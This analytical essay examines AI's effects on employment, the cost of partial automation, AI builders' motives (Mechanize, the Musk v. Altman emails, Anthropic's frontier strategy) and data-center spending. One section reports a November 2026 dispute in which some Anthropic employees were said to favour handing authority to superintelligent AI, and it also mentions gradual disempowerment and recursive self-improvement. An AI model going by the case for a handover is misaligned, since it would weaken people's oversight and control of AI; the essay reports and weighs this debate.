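Payroll records give the clearest sign of an effect on employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) follows 25,000 American firms that used the payroll company ADP throughout the five years to April 2026. In November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, these firms employed 4.6 million workers whose occupations ADP had recorded. Since then, employment of people aged 22 to 25 has fallen by 3.8% a year (about 12% in total) in the occupations most exposed to AI and grown by 2% a year (about 7% in total) in the least exposed. Across all ages the gap is much smaller, with employment growing by 1.1% a year in the most exposed occupations and 2% in the least exposed.

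Young workers' employment also did worse in occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to AI than in those where they delegate less. How much people work alongside AI made no clear difference. This pattern would be expected if AI were replacing beginners, but researchers disagree about the cause. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab cites a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard that found the same age pattern, but no connection with whether a firm encouraged its staff to use AI. Lambert and Schindler attribute the fall in junior hiring to remote work. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, however, found that junior employment dropped sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with other firms. AI has probably contributed, but researchers have not established how much.

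In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labor market, and RAISE US published a larger estimate. RAISE US is a nonprofit that helps workers adapt to AI, with backing from about two dozen companies and philanthropies, according to The Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026). Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the two groups estimate the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The groups attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs and name AI as a possible cause.

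More than half of the 1.5 million is therefore growth that did not happen, and its size depends on assuming that the old trend would have continued. Higher interest rates or overhiring during the pandemic could also have changed the trend. AI is unlikely to explain the first part of the decline, which began in April 2023, when ChatGPT was five months old and few employers had reorganized any work around it.

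Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, supported the July finding of no significant effect by comparing workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude to workers in less exposed jobs. Lichtenberg reports that unemployment had not worsened more in the first group than in the second. The national unemployment rate was 4.2% in June. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the Budget Lab at Yale also found little change. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure had barely moved since ChatGPT's release.

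But McCrory also found that hiring of young workers in highly exposed roles had softened. *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026) contained tentative evidence of this. The March report measured exposure by combining what language models could do with what people were using them for. According to TechInformed, it estimated that the rate at which people found jobs in exposed occupations was 14% lower than in 2022. The result was barely statistically significant.

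These findings are consistent because they measure different things. Suppose a firm employs 100 analysts, ten leave each year for ordinary reasons, and it replaces only five. After a year it has 5% fewer analysts without dismissing anyone. The five graduates it would have hired may stay in school or take other jobs, in which case the unemployment rate doesn't change. If they look for work and find none, they count as unemployed, but a comparison of exposed and unexposed occupations can miss those who have never had a job, because they have no previous occupation.

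The affected group is also small. People aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the Stanford sample, and the most exposed occupations made up 38.3%. If young workers were spread across occupations in the same proportions as everyone else, the gap between a 12% fall and a 7% rise would come to about 25,000 jobs out of 4.6 million, or about 0.5%. The 1.5 million missing jobs are less than 1% of the US labor force. Even if every missing job had left someone unemployed in June, the unemployment rate would have been about 5%. A serious problem for graduates can therefore barely show up in national figures, and all of these effects are far smaller than those of near-total automation would be.

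### When the last few percent cost too much

Employers may also stop well short of full automation because high accuracy is expensive. A simple cost model shows why. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong and a person must redo, N the number of cases a year, and h the cost of redoing one. Suppose that building and running a system with error rate e costs A/e, so that each halving of errors doubles the bill. Then

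total cost = A/e + N·h·e,

which is lowest when e = √(A/(N·h)).

Take a firm that processes 100,000 documents a year and pays $5 for a person to handle each one. If A is $5,000, its costs look like this:

| Documents AI gets wrong | Cost of AI | Cost of human work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 30% | $17,000 | $150,000 | $167,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $50,000 | $100,000 |
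| 5% | $100,000 | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 | $505,000 |

The firm does best by automating 90% of the work. Cutting errors to 1% would cost more than using no AI at all. The model leaves out the cost of finding the errors, which the faked bathroom picture suggests can be large. It also leaves out what Mertens and colleagues call the "last-mile" costs of fitting AI into a particular business.

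On the freelance projects, a client who tries AI first and hires a freelancer if it fails saves money on average only if the attempt and the inspection together cost less than the chance of success times the freelancer's price. At a 15.8% success rate, that limit is about $32 for the median price of $200 and $100 for the average price of $633. Fable 5 was allowed to spend up to $150. The index's own measure of savings counts a failed attempt as saving nothing, although the client would have lost the money spent on it.

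Still, the best level of automation in the model can rise. If better methods cut A to a hundredth of its value, the cheapest error rate falls from 10% to 1%. The same happens if a hundred similar firms share one system whose cost doesn't rise with use. So the model gives good reason to expect partial automation while accuracy is expensive, but much less reason to expect it after that.

### AI as normal technology

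Arvind Narayanan, one of the Princeton computer scientists whom Tawil counts among the patient, argued in July 2026 that no laboratory milestone will suddenly end work. This is part of a view he and Sayash Kapoor call "AI as normal technology". They accept that AI may eventually change the economy as much as electricity did, but expect it to spread in a similar way. A lab improves a method, developers turn it into products, people learn to use those, and firms and laws slowly adapt. A lab breakthrough directly speeds up only the first stage. Developers also learn much of what a job requires only by trying products in real workplaces, where mistakes can do serious harm and experiments take time.

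On this view, announcing AGI would change little by itself, because firms that had not yet reorganized would still have to do so. Epoch's experience fits this view, since it handed over one task when a model became good enough at it and kept the rest. The gradual improvement across thousands of tasks fits too, but it also makes it less likely that people who lose one kind of office job can find safety in another. If AI gets better at all written work at once, it may be improving just as fast at the next job they take.

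People who expect near-total automation reply that these limits apply to today's AI. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose sixfold in under eight months. If the log-odds of success kept rising at the same rate, the score would pass 90% before the end of 2027. This extrapolation is fragile because it uses only two scores, from different setups, and the remaining projects may be harder. But a few more years of progress at a similar pace would reverse the conclusion of the $200 project calculation.

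They add that AI could itself remove these limits. Frontier labs already use AI for much of their own coding. If AI also took over the research, a process called recursive self-improvement, it could lower the cost of accuracy and write the software that connects it to each business. Businesses would need to reorganize less for an AI that used email and ordinary programs as an employee does, and new companies could start with few staff and take customers from slower rivals. McCrory concedes that standard economic models allow for something like a "singularity" if AI automates innovation.

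This reply is strongest for work on a computer, where the obstacles are mainly accuracy, checking and integration. Faster research would not by itself change a licensing law, settle who is liable for an error or build millions of robots. The case for expecting partial automation is therefore fairly strong for the next few years and weaker for the long run. The two sides disagree mostly about whether AI will eventually carry out its own adoption as well as the work itself.

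### Physical work, slow adoption and unposted jobs

None of the project or task tests covers physical work. Mertens and colleagues report a 68% success rate in construction, but only for tasks such as writing a report, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded even local photography. A language model could therefore pass all of these tests while nurses, builders and cleaners kept their jobs. In a survey cited by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms reported relatively large gaps between how much they use robots and autonomous vehicles now and how much they expect to use them in three years.

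Employment data also lag behind adoption, which itself lags behind test results. A model can pass a test on the day of its release, but an employer may take years to rely on it, so stable employment in 2026 mostly reflects older and weaker models. The Stanford lab tracks 12 broader indicators of whether AI is transforming the US economy, such as faster productivity growth. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of a transformation, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two was the share of income that goes to owners of capital, which was already rising long before ChatGPT.

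Jobs that employers never create are the hardest to detect. The Stanford payroll sample excludes firms that opened or closed during the five years, so it misses startups, whether or not they hire young programmers. Data from freelance platforms also miss some of these jobs. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, but a client who makes a logo with ChatGPT instead of hiring a freelancer posts no project. Asking employers which vacancies they decided not to open would give more direct evidence.

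## Why the builders want it: profit, power and influence over outcomes

Automating part of a job can already save an employer money, so AI companies could do good business without replacing most workers. Some founders nevertheless want near-total automation. They may expect to profit from it. They may want power, meaning the ability to decide what happens even if others disagree, or want to keep that power from a rival. They may also want influence over outcomes, because they expect someone to build the technology anyway and think they would do it more safely. A company might buy the same chips for any of these reasons, so announcements, private emails and court testimony are better evidence of motive than spending. In them, founders gave reasons and argued over who would get what.

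### Mechanize and the market for all work

Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, who had worked at Epoch AI, launched the startup Mechanize in April 2025 to enable "the full automation of the economy" as soon as possible. They put the world's wages at about $60 trillion a year, and their announcement, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *You Better Mechanize*, called the market "absurdly large". Their investors include Patrick Collison, a founder of the payments company Stripe, and Jeff Dean of Google.

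Mechanize makes simulated workplaces where other companies can train their AI models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. A simulated accounting office, for example, might contain a set of books with a hidden error and a program that checks whether the model found it. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Mechanize predicts that a shortage of realistic environments will soon hold this method back, and says its immediate goal is to remove that bottleneck. The founders also want to simulate interruptions, cooperation with colleagues and long projects without clear criteria for success. Scoring such work is much harder than checking whether code runs, which a program can do easily.

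Mechanize can earn money from these environments long before full automation arrives, whichever lab achieves it first. On a podcast around the time of the launch, founders Besiroglu and Erdil said that an AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive between 2040 and 2045. They said the computing power used for AI had grown about ten-billion-fold in ten years and could perhaps grow only another thousandfold before slowing down. Profits twenty years away are worth much less today than profits that start soon, so investors in Mechanize have good reason to care about sales to AI labs as well as the world's wage bill.

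In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that nobody can prevent full automation. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and once those exist, several people often invent it at about the same time. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult, for instance, independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminum in 1886. Societies can do without a technology like nuclear power, which has good substitutes, but not one like nuclear weapons, which offer a quick and overwhelming advantage. Full automation would offer such an advantage, because a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once, while a cleaner with better tools can still clean only one. The three founders conclude that they can only hasten full automation or wait for others to bring it about. They prefer to hasten it because they expect great abundance and medical cures that would extend billions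 of lives.

Even if full automation is inevitable, that does not justify Mechanize's work. The company barely speeds up automation if others would soon build the same environments, and if it does speed it up, people have some choice over the timing. Barnett and colleagues accept that governments can delay a technology. They say there are no human clones because cloning has been feasible for only about one generation, but a delay that long would exceed the 15 to 20 years they expected full automation to take. The case for hurrying therefore depends on their claim that full automation would be good.

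Critics mostly attacked that claim. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the founders had no solution to "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence as companies and governments stop needing them. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who works on AI risk, agreed that automating most labor would be a giant prize for companies but expected a huge loss for most people. He also thought this automation would contribute directly to a runaway increase in AI's abilities. Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that people who had developed tests of AI's abilities as a public good were now using that work to speed up AI. Besiroglu denied that the founders had been part of the AI safety community.

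Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, partly defended Mechanize because he preferred AI that automates particular tasks to a general superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. Ngo replied that Mechanize's product was one of the least specialized AI products he had heard a company pitch, since coordinating with others and adapting to setbacks are useful for almost anything. Ngo's argument is stronger, because the founders' stated aim is to cover everything people do at their jobs.

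Thezvi traces much of the disagreement to timing. If superintelligence is as far away as the founders think, better environments will mainly produce useful software for years, and society will have time to adapt. If it is close, better environments will shorten the time left to make it safe. The founders could be sincere about the benefits, but acting on their ideals has so far also been good for their business, so their conduct doesn't show which matters more to them.

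### The fight over who would control OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had a less obvious profit motive at first, since they set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. Elon Musk, its main early donor, sued in 2024, accusing Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying its nonprofit mission. The case, which went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026, made many of the founders' emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects those emails and others that OpenAI published.

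OpenAI's founders feared Google, which owned DeepMind. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". That April he described OpenAI's purpose as preventing any single company or person from controlling AI.

By mid-2017 the founders thought they needed far more money than donors would give. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, estimated that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware, an enormous sum for a nonprofit that then had 55 staff. Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discussed a for-profit company and argued over who would run it. At the end of August Shivon Zilis, a go-between, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever had one non-negotiable condition, which was that no single person could have absolute control of AGI.

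Musk answered on September 13 with a plan for the board. He would have the right to appoint four directors, and the other founders would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as the board grew to perhaps 16 members, when his four seats would give him 25% of the votes. However, a new director would need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so Musk's four appointees could have blocked every newcomer and kept their four-to-three majority. The other founders could have blocked newcomers too, but that would have preserved Musk's majority.

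Sutskever rejected this arrangement in an email of September 20 that Brockman also signed. They warned Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had denied wanting that, but they wrote that the negotiation had shown them how important control was to him, and they expected him to keep it once AGI was near. They said they shared his fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, and saw no sense in trying to prevent one by creating a company in which Musk could become the dictator.

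In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman said they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to Altman, and asked whether AGI was truly his "primary motivation". They also admitted that they had avoided the question of control partly because they were thinking about what their shares would be worth in two or three years. Nine minutes later Musk replied that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI unless they committed to staying with the nonprofit.

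The witnesses disagreed about what Musk had wanted. Altman testified that Musk claimed to want control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). When the others asked what would happen to his control if he died, Musk reportedly suggested passing it to his children. Brockman testified that Musk stormed out of a meeting after the others refused him absolute control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Musk ‘was going to hit me,’ OpenAI executive says at trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as the defender of OpenAI's original safety mission, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). He also testified that his larger stake would have reflected his being the biggest financial backer, and that he had begun to lose confidence in Altman and Brockman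 during the 2017 talks.

ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes Brockman's 2017 diary: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was now worth nearly $30 billion. OpenAI claims that Musk wanted $80 billion for a city on Mars and that he said he needed and deserved a majority of the shares. Altman testified that he has no direct stake in OpenAI, though he has an indirect one through the startup investor Y Combinator.

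On May 18, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims. PBS reported that Musk promised to appeal. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or who had sought control.

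The emails from before the lawsuit are better evidence than the testimony, and they strongly suggest that fear of someone else's power helped drive the founders. This fear gives a founder a reason to reach AGI first, even one who doesn't want power, and then gives that founder's partners a reason to worry about the founder.

### How power could concentrate without a plan

The founders worried about individuals having too much control. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Carvalho (2025) describes how human-level AI could concentrate power even if nobody tried to seize it, and presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome.

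The process begins with governments that badly need economic growth and fear falling behind other countries. They exempt AI companies from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them, and limit competition among them. With cheap capital and lighter regulation, these companies buy energy suppliers, chipmakers and firms that use AI. They can also take the profits of firms they don't own by raising prices once those firms depend on them, which economists call the hold-up problem.

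Suppose a firm replaces staff who cost $10 million a year with AI that costs $2 million. Going back to human staff would cost an extra $3 million for hiring and training. A sole AI supplier could therefore raise its price to almost $13 million for the first year before rehiring became cheaper. If a second supplier offers an equally good system for $2 million and switching costs $1 million, the first can charge no more than about $3 million. As with the wage-bill prize, how much the supplier can collect depends mainly on competition.

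Economic power would then become political power. As people lost their jobs, governments would collect less income tax and depend more on the AI companies for revenue. Those companies could cut off a country or a firm from AI, which Carvalho compares to a national strike. Elites have supported public education and other reforms partly because they needed productive workers and soldiers. If machines did that work, elites would have less reason to support those reforms.

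The first part of this sequence depends on AI staying expensive and hard to copy. Carvalho concedes that AI companies would lose market power if human-level AI were cheap, and thinks DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 made that much more likely. But cheap AI would not restore people's bargaining power, since employers and governments would still need fewer people. The analysis barely covers what builders want, but it means their good intentions would be a weak safeguard. Carvalho puts more trust in competition policy and changes to political institutions.

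### "Going to happen anyway"

Altman argued for influence in an email to Musk in May 2015, before OpenAI existed. He thought people almost certainly could not stop AI, and that if it was "going to happen anyway" it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". In its charter, OpenAI later turned this argument into a policy of staying at the cutting edge.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives a fuller version. Anthropic expected AI progress to continue, though it might have preferred a slower transition, and did not know how to make very powerful systems behave well. It argued that safety researchers need access to the largest models, since some dangers may appear only when AI is close to human level and some safety methods work only on large models. If companies that care about safety were too cautious, their researchers would "only ever engage with systems that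 are far behind the frontier". Anthropic also acknowledged that safety research could speed up the release of dangerous technology. In a later text, quoted by the forum commenter kouteiheika, Anthropic calls its position a "calculated bet" that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", careful labs should be at the frontier.

But any company can make this argument, and each new company adds to the race. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to DeepMind. Seven of OpenAI's leaders then left and formed Anthropic, and Musk started xAI. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk in January 2018 that an organization too poor to compete seriously with Google might make things worse by publishing research that Google could copy.

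Suppose the chance of a disaster is 20% if a company stays out. Its entry adds 2 percentage points because rivals hurry, but if it ends up leading, its caution subtracts 10 points. Entry lowers the risk only if the company has more than a 20% chance of leading. A company that puts its chance of leading at 30% will enter, expecting to reduce the risk by 1 point.

But if five companies each believe they have a 30% chance of leading, they can't all be right, because the chances add up to 150%. Together they add 10 points of risk. If one of them leads and all five are as careful as they think, the leader's caution removes those 10 points, leaving the risk unchanged. If only one is that careful and each is equally likely to lead, the risk rises to 28%.

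Defenders can reply that a company controls only its own decision. If four others have already entered, a fifth can't undo their effect by staying out. The fifth may also do some good without leading, by publishing safety methods that others adopt or by finding evidence of danger that persuades governments to act. Anthropic promised to "sound the alarm" if safety turned out to be close to impossible. A careful company can also hold back. Anthropic trained its first Claude model in spring 2022 but used it for safety research before releasing any version to the public, and it generally did not publish research that would make AI more capable.

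This reply is a fairly good argument for working close to the frontier, but a much weaker one for pushing it forward. According to a critique summarized in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, Anthropic's leaders repeatedly gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would not push the frontier and would release only "second-best" models. It then released Claude 3 Opus and later models that it described as advancing the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. Anthropic could argue that a weaker company would attract less money and have less influence. But that argument would justify almost any degree of racing unless it included a point at which the company would stop.

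### The dispute of November 2026

Builders who want influence over outcomes also have to decide how much influence to leave to people once AI is more capable than humans. Mills (2026) reported on November 25, in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, that some Anthropic employees expected humanity to hand authority to superintelligent AI and thought that in many cases it should. Using examples such as self-driving cars, they argued that if AI could prevent deaths much better than people, refusing to let it decide would lead to more deaths. Mills also cited Amodei, who had said earlier that society would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they decided less well.

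Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, rejected any "handover" of society to AI. Altman had said earlier that month that people should have "agency over the future". Neither named Anthropic. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them thought a handover would be good.

Amodei replied the same day. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and insisted that AI remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He opposed letting AI govern but thought that letting it drive a car or design a cancer drug was clearly desirable in many cases (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). He accused his rivals of repeating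 slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026). But Amodei did not address his own earlier remarks (The Straits Times, 2026, *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*).

Amodei's distinction is reasonable for driving and drug design but harder to maintain under near-total automation, because judges, tax inspectors and army officers also do paid work. A law could require a person to make the final decision, but an official who must approve 500 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each and would rarely use this formal control. Neither Amodei's distinction nor his rivals' general support for human agency establishes how much time, knowledge and authority such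 a person should have.

The dispute is weak evidence of anyone's motives. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately feared that talk of a handover would feed a public backlash, which gave them a commercial reason to object to it. Anthropic had just gone public, and its shares fell below their initial price on the day Amodei replied. OpenAI has done slightly more than repeat a slogan. In August, *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026) presented a small OpenAI team that studies how society could preserve individual rights and agency, though a research team costs much less than giving up a profitable product.

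### What each motive predicts

Builders seeking profit, power or influence over outcomes would act differently from one another if racing became unprofitable, if they had to share control, or if every rival agreed to slow down.

| Main motive | If profit margins vanished | If others gained a share of control | If all rivals agreed to slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Cut spending or leave | Accept for a good enough price | Agree if it cut costs more than revenue |
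| Power | Continue as long as money lasted | Resist, leave or start a rival | Agree only if they kept their position |
| Influence over outcomes | Continue with donors or public money | Accept if the others were at least as careful | Agree readily, since no one less careful would get ahead |

None of these founders has had to decide whether to continue with no hope of profit. OpenAI's early years come closest, and they suggest that profit was not the only motive. Musk gave about $38 million to a nonprofit, and in September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman offered to give up shares and personal control to keep working with him. Investors later made profit more important. The $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would have turned into debt unless the company restructured and let investors own shares without a cap on profits, Fortune (2026) reports. A lab that depends on such investors may pursue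 profit even if its founders mainly want something else.

When the others refused Musk's terms, he stopped donating, left the board in February 2018 and started xAI in 2023. In 2025 he made an unsolicited offer of $97 billion for control of OpenAI. These actions match the prediction in the table for someone who wants power. However, a person who cared only about safety and trusted nobody else would have done much the same, and Altman testified that Musk trusted only himself to make difficult decisions. Musk's response to the contract might have helped distinguish the two explanations, since someone who wanted only temporary control would have had little reason not to sign. But the claim that he refused to sign comes from his opponent in court.

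OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he was back within five days, after employees protested, and the directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley lost their seats. His return seems to reflect both his resistance to outside control and other people's interests. Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, testified that he then supported his return to keep the company from being destroyed. OpenAI has since accepted some limits. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of critics, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions before they let OpenAI restructure. One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they make decisions on safety and security. OpenAI needed the officials' permission, so its agreement doesn't show that it would have chosen these limits freely.

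Brockman wrote to Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI should not be willing "to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". The charter was consistent with this, since it promised to help a careful rival that was ahead. Altman left that promise out of the 2026 principles, which fits the motive of influence over outcomes less well. In his November reply, Amodei accepted that it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI and to limit AI's ability to develop stronger systems by itself. He and others have made broader proposals to slow down, but they give up little by endorsing one until rivals sign a binding agreement.

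On balance, profit best explains what OpenAI's investors demanded, and fear of a rival gaining control best explains why its founders started the company and then fell out. The builders' concern for outcomes was probably sincere, since it appears in the private emails as well as the public texts, but they clearly lost money or control because of it in only a few cases.

### Selected documents

Both sides in *Musk v. Altman* chose the documents that helped them. Musk's lawyers quoted notes from a call in which he wanted OpenAI to remain an "essentially" philanthropic endeavor. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of those notes, in which Musk was asking how to turn the nonprofit into something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", both types of for-profit company. OpenAI also left gaps in the extracts it published.

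Lines that embarrass the side that published them deserve more trust. OpenAI's extracts include Brockman's private note, "the true answer is that we want him out". But a diary entry may record a passing mood, and Musk and his partners wrote many of the emails to win a negotiation. The judge told the lawyers that the trial was not about the safety risks of AI, according to ABC7 News, so they had less reason to look for documents about them.

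Companies have even more freedom to choose what they publish. Barnett and colleagues' essay on inevitability ends with a job advertisement for software engineers, and Anthropic wrote its 2023 statement partly to win support for safety research. Anthropic did admit in the statement that working on AI might have biased its view of how fast the technology would advance.

The lawsuit also exposed OpenAI far more than its competitors. The emails mostly date from 2015 to 2018, when OpenAI was small, and there is no comparable collection from Google DeepMind. Mills cites only one slide from Anthropic, which came out in litigation and described the company's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Without the rest of the presentation, it is impossible to tell whether the slide's author was proposing a plan, exaggerating or joking.

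## What the spending on data centers says about beliefs

Founders can choose which emails and essays to publish, but a company that builds a data center loses money if the customers don't come. Spending on data centers is therefore harder to fake than a forecast, though it can be consistent with several beliefs.

### The record up to October 2026

Five companies build most of the infrastructure for AI. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, collected their capex from company filings, in billions of dollars:

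| Year | Amazon | Alphabet (Google) | Microsoft | Meta | Oracle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 64 | 31 | 24 | 31 | 5 | 155 |
| 2023 | 53 | 32 | 28 | 28 | 9 | 150 |
| 2024 | 83 | 53 | 44 | 39 | 7 | 226 |
| 2025 | 132 | 91 | 65 | 72 | 21 | 381 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 200 | 180 | 175 | 135 | 65 | 755 |
| 2027 (estimate) | 285 | 255 | 250 | 195 | 105 | 1,090 |

Some counts of 2025 spending are higher, at about $448 billion. Part of the gap is probably because Microsoft's financial year ends in June and Oracle's in May, so the table misses their latest months. The table also includes some spending that has little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

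The companies have since raised their plans for 2026. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the October guidance at $220 billion for Amazon, $195–205 billion for Alphabet, $170 billion for Microsoft and $135–145 billion for Meta, a total of $720–740 billion. Oracle's $65 billion would bring the total to about $795 billion. Microsoft had cut its figure by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. None of the companies has given a number for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend a trillion dollars between them that year.

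Even the earlier forecast for 2026 equals 2.4% of US GDP, while investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% in the late 1990s. The comparison is rough because the companies also build abroad. The spending now uses up most of the cash these businesses produce. Over the twelve months to September, the four largest spenders had $62 billion left after capital spending, down from $209 billion a year earlier. In the third quarter, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta each spent more than they took in.

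The companies have also made spending commitments that extend well beyond next year. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion in future purchase commitments, including chips, energy and equipment for resale, and another $152 billion in leases and other obligations that had not yet begun. Microsoft's leases on facilities it had not yet occupied grew from $93 billion in June 2025 to $197 billion in March 2026.

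Frontier labs mostly rent their computers, so their own capital spending is a poor guide to what they expect. Anthropic's was only $482 million in the first half of 2026. But Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven contracts for computing capacity worth $630 billion. Tully says Anthropic must pay 70% of that, $441 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity. This is about six and a half years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. Other readers of the same filing put Anthropic's total commitments at $750 billion or about $800 billion, probably because they include more kinds of obligation.

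### The productivity jump that would justify the spending

Wachter and Wachter apply revealed preference to these figures. They assume that the five companies invest only as much as will pay, and then work out what the companies must believe about AI. The model treats the companies as an "AI sector" with the production formula

Y = z^(2/3) · K^(1/3),

where Y is output, K is capital (here mainly data centers and chips) and z is productivity. A company should keep adding capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover its cost. Wachter and Wachter put that cost at 40 cents a year, made up of a 15% return for investors and the 25% of the equipment that wears out or becomes obsolete. With this formula, the amount of capital worth owning rises exactly in step with productivity. If productivity doubles, a company should own twice as much equipment, so the growth of its equipment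 reveals how far it thinks productivity has risen.

Let K₀ be the capital the companies started with, d the share that wears out each year, m the number by which productivity multiplies, and I the total they spend over four years. Then

I = K₀ · (d + (m − 1) + 3·d·m).

The three terms cover replacing what wears out in the first year, expanding to the new level, and maintaining the larger stock for three more years.

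Suppose a company has $100 billion of equipment and loses a quarter of it each year. If nothing changes, it spends $25 billion a year on replacements, or $100 billion over four years. If productivity doubles, it spends $25 billion on replacements and $100 billion on expansion in the first year, then $50 billion in each of the next three, for a total of $275 billion. Someone who saw the company spend $275 billion could infer that it believed productivity had doubled.

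For the real companies, Wachter and Wachter assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced the quarter that had worn out, which means they owned about $620 billion of capital. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion. Solving the equation for m gives

m = (I/K₀ + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d) = (2,452/620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.69.

The spending on data centers makes sense if the AI sector's productivity has risen about 2.7 times. With a smaller increase, the companies would lose money on the last data centers they built.

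October's higher guidance barely changes the result, but other inputs matter more. Three quarters of the spending in the sum is forecast or estimated. If spending in 2027 only matched the earlier forecast for 2026, the multiple would fall to 2.4. It would fall to 2.3 if equipment lasted six years, as Alphabet assumes for its servers, instead of four. The formula also treats the whole expansion as happening in 2024, although most of the money is being spent in 2026 and 2027. Wachter and Wachter calculate in their slides that correcting for this would raise the multiple to between 3.4 and 5.0. The method supports only a rough estimate, a jump of between two and five times.

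A jump of this size would still be far from near-total automation. At 40 cents per dollar, the enlarged stock of capital has to earn about $670 billion a year, up from about $250 billion. The $420 billion increase is around 0.7% of the $60 trillion that employers worldwide pay in wages. Customers could pay that much for tools that make their staff more productive without replacing any of them, and some of the money could come from advertising.

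### From one jump to 58 points of growth

The AI sector produced about 3.1% of output before the jump. If its output rises to 2.7 times its earlier level while the rest of the economy stays the same, total output grows by 1.7 × 3.1%, or about 5%. Wachter and Wachter's fuller calculation gives 5.4%. They contrast this with the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. The two figures aren't fully comparable, since the 5.4% includes output from the added data centers, but the gap is still wide.

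They then suppose that there is a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP by 2030 | AI sector's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 8.0% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 19.0% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 38.7% |

Wachter and Wachter put growth in the singularity scenario at about 40 points in their introduction, but at 58 in their abstract, results and conclusion. The arithmetic supports 58, since three jumps by a factor of 2.69 multiply the AI sector's output about 19.5 times, and 18.5 times 3.1% is 57%. In the introduction, they may have confused growth with the AI sector's share of output, which is 39%.

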